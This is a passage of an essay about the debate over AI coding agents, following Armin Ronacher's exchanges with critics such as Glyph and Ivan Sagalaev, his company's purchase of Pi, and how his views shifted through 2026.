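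Willison (2025) thought the frustrated tone of Ptacek's essay captured how it can feel to argue that these tools are useful. He later added Ptacek's explanation that he wanted to disrupt an unproductive stalemate, not necessarily to persuade anyone. The blogger Ludicity had meant to ignore the essay but replied after it began circulating in communities they respected. *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* opens with another writer's verdict of "half-baked ideas and shoddy reasoning". Ronacher called the essay humorous, so people who had just read in it that they were acting out of spite had some reason to feel that he was dismissing them too.

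### Glyph's reasons for opting out

In *I Think I’m Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, Glyph Lefkowitz, who publishes under his first name, explained why he couldn't make a case that ought to convince someone who disagreed. He had "woefully little experience" with the tools, almost every attempt to use them had gone badly, and he found them so unpleasant that he considered his own analysis hopelessly biased.

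Glyph tried to separate the unpleasantness of coding with a model from his other objections. He read the change history of a login component that a self-described AI sceptic had built with a model. Then he imagined that the model's makers had obtained their training data ethically, that nobody had forced workers to use it, that it needed little energy, and that working this way really was more efficient. He still wouldn't have wanted to use it. He loves code review because the other programmer learns from it and he gets to know how they think. He wrote that an agent forgets his corrections and makes mistakes where a person wouldn't, in the places a reviewer is least likely to notice.

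Most of his other objections were about harm to other people. He expected an investment crash and mass layoffs. He had once thought worries about energy were overstated, but changed his mind after seeing figures that were very bad even though they were incomplete. He compared using AI for learning to taking a forklift to the gym. He had seen women on YouTube, at least one of them in Texas, recommend uploading menstrual records to ChatGPT. He also accused AI companies of ignoring laws and norms when they copied websites, and of damaging the sites by doing so.

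Glyph also explained why the debate wore him out. If he got a bad result, someone would tell him to try a paid model, then a different one, then an agent. If he worried about energy, he could run a small model on his own computer, and if he worried about copying, perhaps somebody had trained a model with permission. No single product resolved all these objections. He could have tested a small local model without violating his principles, but the results wouldn't have disproved what people claimed about the large ones. This was a real dilemma, but it meant that his doubts about what agents could do rested on very little use of them.

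### What Ronacher answered

Ronacher limited his reply of 10 June to text and code. He didn't want to speculate about why Glyph's experiences differed from his, but he thought he had got better results by learning to use the tools. He linked to a video of his agent fixing problems in a library, so readers had at least one example to judge. Still, Glyph had complained about answers like "learn to use it better", because a critic can never show that they have practised enough.

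Ronacher's best evidence was about adoption. Glyph had written that executives were forcing AI on people who mostly wouldn't bother with it otherwise, and cited articles about Shopify's mandate and about workplaces where mandates had produced little use. Ronacher recalled that Sentry did not notice how many employees were using AI until the invoices piled up in their expense claims. He also had friends outside the industry who paid for ChatGPT themselves and hid it from employers who tried to prevent its use. These cases show that some people wanted the tools enough to pay for them, but not how common that was. Ronacher acknowledged that companies like Shopify existed, but his belief that quiet adoption was more widespread was a guess.

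On code review, Ronacher answered Glyph's preference with his own. He reviewed code to get it merged, and he helped colleagues grow mostly in separate conversations. He liked that an agent took criticism patiently and that he didn't have to worry about overloading it with small complaints, though he admitted that the novelty hadn't worn off. But Glyph had also made a factual claim about mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss, and Ronacher's reply didn't address it. Three months later, Ronacher's own flawed rate limiter was a good example of such a mistake.

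Ronacher's argument about energy was much weaker. He wrote that electric cars would require more electricity anyway and that the climate problem would remain about the same until the world moved to renewables. He thought new demand might even help, since solar power was the cheapest option. He supported the claim about solar with a footnote, but gave no figure for AI's consumption and no evidence that the new data centres would run on solar. Glyph had linked to a Politico report on a backlash in Memphis against Elon Musk's data company, with "How come I can't breathe?" in its headline, and cheaper solar panels elsewhere wouldn't have helped the people there.

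On copying, Ronacher mostly restated his values. He had always thought that copyright lasted too long and that scraping, the automated copying of websites, was beneficial. He doubted that individual scrapers had become more aggressive and suspected that there were simply more of them, though the difference may not matter to a website owner whose server is failing. Glyph agreed that intellectual property had been a bad idea. Ronacher did not answer Glyph's objection that a few billionaires could now break the rules while ordinary people couldn't.

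Education was the subject on which Ronacher claimed the most first-hand experience. He learned poorly from books and had used language models extensively since the early days of ChatGPT. He prompted a model to teach his son by asking questions, and had it explain hash tables, a way of storing data for quick lookup. On cheating, he argued that a student who cheats was only trying to pass a test. But a student can start an essay purely for the grade and still learn something while struggling with it. Glyph worried about losing that struggle, and the example of a curious child whose parent is a programmer is weak evidence against that concern.

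Ronacher responded to Glyph's exhaustion with the advice to "just assume AI will win out". He had moved from GitHub Copilot to Cursor to Claude Code himself, and found it calming to think that he knew the outcome and could ignore the details of how it would come about. This may help someone who is tired of keeping up with new products, but Glyph's problem was that he thought the outcome might be bad and couldn't settle whether he was right.

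Ronacher didn't address privacy, disinformation or the legal risk of putting AI-written code into other people's projects, and his only point about economics was that competition would reduce profits. He ended by saying he no longer felt the need to argue for his choices. That is reasonable for a programmer choosing tools, but six days earlier he had called optimism the more reasonable stance for everyone.

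### The quarrel on Mastodon

In December 2025 Ronacher asked on Mastodon whether the platform was "still massively against AI" or had moved towards acceptance. Ivan Sagalaev, the main author of the highlight.js library, quoted parts of the discussion that followed on his blog, Software Maniacs. He wrote that he was responding because a bad argument from a prominent person starts to look like common wisdom if nobody challenges it.

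Miguel Grinberg asked Ronacher to write "LLMs" (large language models) instead of "AI", since AI covers many things, some good and some bad. Ronacher answered that language models were a subset of AI and that he didn't see why the precision would matter. When others persisted, he replied that people can work on specific concerns but not on abstract fears. He wrote that he had many concerns of his own about how society would deal with AI, and that policing the word did very little to address them.

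Sagalaev replied that nobody had been massively against AI when it meant recognising images or translating text. Someone who welcomes those uses but objects to chatbots can't give a simple answer to Ronacher's question. The participants probably all knew which products he meant, so the wording needn't have stopped the conversation. But by calling the request policing, Ronacher avoided the reason people gave for it. Sagalaev also listed harms he considered concrete, including lost privacy, polluted information and AI-written code that nobody knows how to fix.

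The tone of inevitability irritated him most. He read the question as asking whether the peons had accepted their fate yet. The one comment on his post came from LXj, who detested what TikTok was doing to people's minds but couldn't stop even their own girlfriend from using it. LXj asked what "not accepting" such a thing would involve, and added that language models at least had useful applications. LXj's question is a fair one to put to an individual, but a society has more options, and someone can expect language models to stay while still wanting rules about privacy or pollution.

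Sagalaev cited Willison as someone who discussed the technology without any backlash. That overstates the difference, since Willison was familiar enough with the frustration of these arguments to recognise it in Ptacek's essay, which he had recommended despite its insults. But Willison usually shows what he tried and what happened, and readers can accept or dismiss that more easily than a question about whether they have changed their minds yet.

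Ronacher attributed much of the resistance to differences in audience. Posting as mitsuhiko, he told another user that Mastodon had more people who reject AI and probably more Europeans, while his Twitter followers were "all in on AI" and more often American. The other user, a left-winger who tried out ideas in Cursor, agreed about Mastodon but thought politics mattered more than geography. Neither explanation shows whether the objections are right.

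The ill feeling lasted into February 2026, when cwebber, in *Armin was once one of the most prolific programmers in Python*, found it sad that Ronacher said he never wrote code anymore, and that people like him stayed on programming forums only to talk about running agents. In June 2025 he had still been writing some code. In the same discussion, SnoopJ accused him of "sneering at people who don't use" AI, but admitted that this wasn't a charitable reading. Glyph said he wouldn't mind if these people merely stopped talking about programming, but he was angry about the mess their work left for others.

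Mario Zechner (2026), Pi's creator, gave a more favorable account of Ronacher in *I've sold out*. He recalled arguing about politics with him on an Austrian forum some 14 years earlier, when Ronacher was never emotional or aggressive and the two sometimes reached a new understanding. Zechner is now his friend and colleague, so he isn't a neutral judge. Ronacher's replies on Mastodon were also calm, but critics complained that he could be polite and still not engage with what they had said.

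### How much of a convert he was

An endorsement is more credible when it comes from a former doubter with nothing to sell. In *Armin Ronacher* (2025), Willison took Ronacher's "90%" more seriously than the claims of people selling AI tools, on the grounds that Ronacher had nothing to sell. The Hacker News commenter namaria, who had suspected the usual hype in June, wanted to see whole teams and companies getting far ahead with agents and did not accept a respected programmer's enthusiasm as a substitute.

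Ronacher published a warning in 2023 about connecting language models to the world, but by his own account he was already learning from them around that time. In January 2025, months before he took up Claude Code, he wrote a post about how he used language models. In it he called himself an enthusiastic user but no expert, and complained of an "almost religious resistance" to AI on the social network Bluesky.

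Ronacher's real change of mind was about agents. According to Zechner, their friend Peter was shouting on Twitter in April 2025 that agents worked. Zechner and Ronacher were sceptical, but they bought Claude Code subscriptions and "stopped sleeping for a while". In May the three met at Peter's flat in Vienna and built a program together. Peter later created OpenClaw, and people began calling the group the Vienna School of Agentic Coding.

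Ronacher's conversion was genuine but quick and narrow. Direct experience overcame his doubts about agents in particular, which is poor evidence that it would change the mind of someone like Glyph, who disliked much more about the tools. The three friends tried the tools together and commented on each other's drafts, so their agreement shouldn't count as three independent reports.

### Money and attachment

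In his December review of the year, Ronacher admitted that he had "nothing beyond vibes" to support even his preference for Claude. The friend who got him hooked on it had since moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and was happy with it. Ronacher also warned that many people who shared opinions online had invested in a product or were paid to promote it. He added that some might have invested because they already liked the product, but that owning part of it could then change their views.

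The warning soon applied to Ronacher himself. According to the conference page for his talk with Poncela Cubeiro, he and Colin Daymond Hanna had set up Earendil as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one. Earendil began working on an AI agent for email. That gave him an interest in AI's success, though he wasn't selling programmers a coding tool when he wrote "90%".

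On 31 January 2026 Ronacher published a post praising Pi, which he called the agent he used almost exclusively, and joked that he had become "more and more of a shill" for it. Zechner says that Ronacher and Hanna had gently tried to recruit him the previous September, but Ronacher didn't mention this in the post. Ronacher also wrote that OpenClaw, which had suddenly become famous, ran on Pi, and Zechner says this helped attract investors and large companies. Zechner asked Ronacher and Hanna for advice about the offers he received, and in February they called to make their own. Earendil now owns Pi, and Zechner is a shareholder.

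None of this suggests the praise was insincere. Ronacher used Pi every day, and people often buy what they admire. Both men announced the deal on 8 April, and the core of Pi remains free for anyone to copy. But the company plans to sell additional features, so readers should treat any comparisons he has made since then between Pi and other agents as coming from an owner.

His criticism of AI may also be self-interested. In *Mario and Earendil*, Ronacher (2026) warned that AI systems were producing slop, noise and insincere email, then presented Lefos, his company's assistant, as a more thoughtful alternative. Pi works with models from many suppliers, so his company would also benefit from the freely downloadable models he called for in September. But it's hard to see what he gained by publishing the failure of his $1,200 Astra experiment.

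Some readers were more struck by Ronacher's further admission in the December review that he found it increasingly hard not to form "parasocial bonds", or one-sided emotional attachments, with some of his tools. He had spent two years training himself to see language models as "mere token tumblers", but this no longer worked. That made him uncomfortable, especially when he worked with people who rejected the systems outright.

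One Hacker News commenter appreciated his frankness but found it dystopian that very smart people were sleepwalking into such bonds. It reminded the commenter of the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Another expected wider social problems because a chatbot, unlike an online celebrity, answers you personally. A third advised typing only keywords, as in a search engine. That started a long argument about punctuation, in which several people said they wrote to models in full sentences because it helped them think or kept up a good habit.

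Ronacher's admitted attachment bears on his reliability, because someone attached to a tool may forgive its mistakes too easily. But readers knew about the attachment only because he told them, and he presented it as a danger.

### His answers in 2026

By the following May he had gone to the other extreme and was calling agents "clankers", a science-fiction term for robots. Some Hacker News readers thought it sounded like a slur. In *Clanker*, Ronacher (2026) explained that he wanted a word that kept the machine at a distance. He argued that "agent" implies someone who can take responsibility, whereas he is responsible for any pull request his tool opens. He rejected the comparison with racism because a model isn't a person. But he acknowledged that some people used the word in racist jokes, and said he would give it up if that became its main meaning.

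This was quite a change from December, when he had seen little point in being precise about the word "AI". He now argued at length that a misleading word can hide who is to blame, which is close to what his critics on Mastodon had told him.

He also came closer to their arguments than in any earlier answer. He listed people whom AI harmed or who felt harmed by it, including those whose work is copied, badly treated data labellers, neighbours of data centres who face higher electricity bills, and users whose delusions a chatbot encourages. He wrote that calling people who don't adopt AI "misguided" or "afraid" wouldn't do. In June 2025 he had put "stealing" in quotation marks and suggested that rising energy demand might be a service. He didn't explicitly withdraw those views or propose a remedy, but he no longer treated the objections as a failure of curiosity.

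Two weeks later, in *Communities of Not*, Ronacher (2026) turned to how critics behave. He described groups that build an identity around refusing something, such as cars, children or language models. When a respected programmer tries a language model, the group feels betrayed by someone who never joined it, and its members pile on. He says in a footnote that the recent "mob" against rsync, a widely used program for copying files, prompted the post, so he wasn't simply defending himself. He accepted that resistance could be legitimate and admitted that he had behaved this way himself.

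Such attacks do happen. In the February discussion about Ronacher, a user called kye said that people avoided showing projects they had made with AI because doing so would invite personal abuse. This partly answers the sceptics' complaint that enthusiasts never show their work. But the description doesn't fit Glyph, who blamed his own bias and conceded he might be wrong, or Sagalaev, who quoted Ronacher and argued with what he said. Ronacher also didn't consider whether enthusiasm can become an identity, although he had belonged to a group of sleepless friends that had its own nickname.

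In August, Ronacher (2026) responded in *Anger, Anxiety and Agency* to a popular Lobsters comment that asked how anyone could work in tech and not be angry. He wrote that he understood anxiety better. Anger needs someone to blame, he argued, and the managers people blame are often just as lost. He too was uncertain, as a programmer about what his profession would become and as a company owner about where it would be safe to stand. On some days the change felt liberating, and on others he woke up feeling that "the ground is crumbling beneath me".

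Here he did respond to an actual argument, that companies will keep the gains from AI and employees won't. He replied that a growing share of companies' costs was going to the large AI labs, and that many of the gains were appearing in people's side projects. He gave no figures for either claim, and gains in a side project do little for someone who loses their job. He also wrote that there were villains, that some people would profit while many wouldn't, and that he feared the industry was ignoring its effects on society and the climate.

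He still asked angry readers to experiment with the technology first and "earn the right to decide when resistance is warranted". That makes sense for a programmer who wants to argue about whether agents write good code, but much less for the people on his own list from May, since someone living next to a data centre can reasonably object to the electricity bill without having tried Claude Code.
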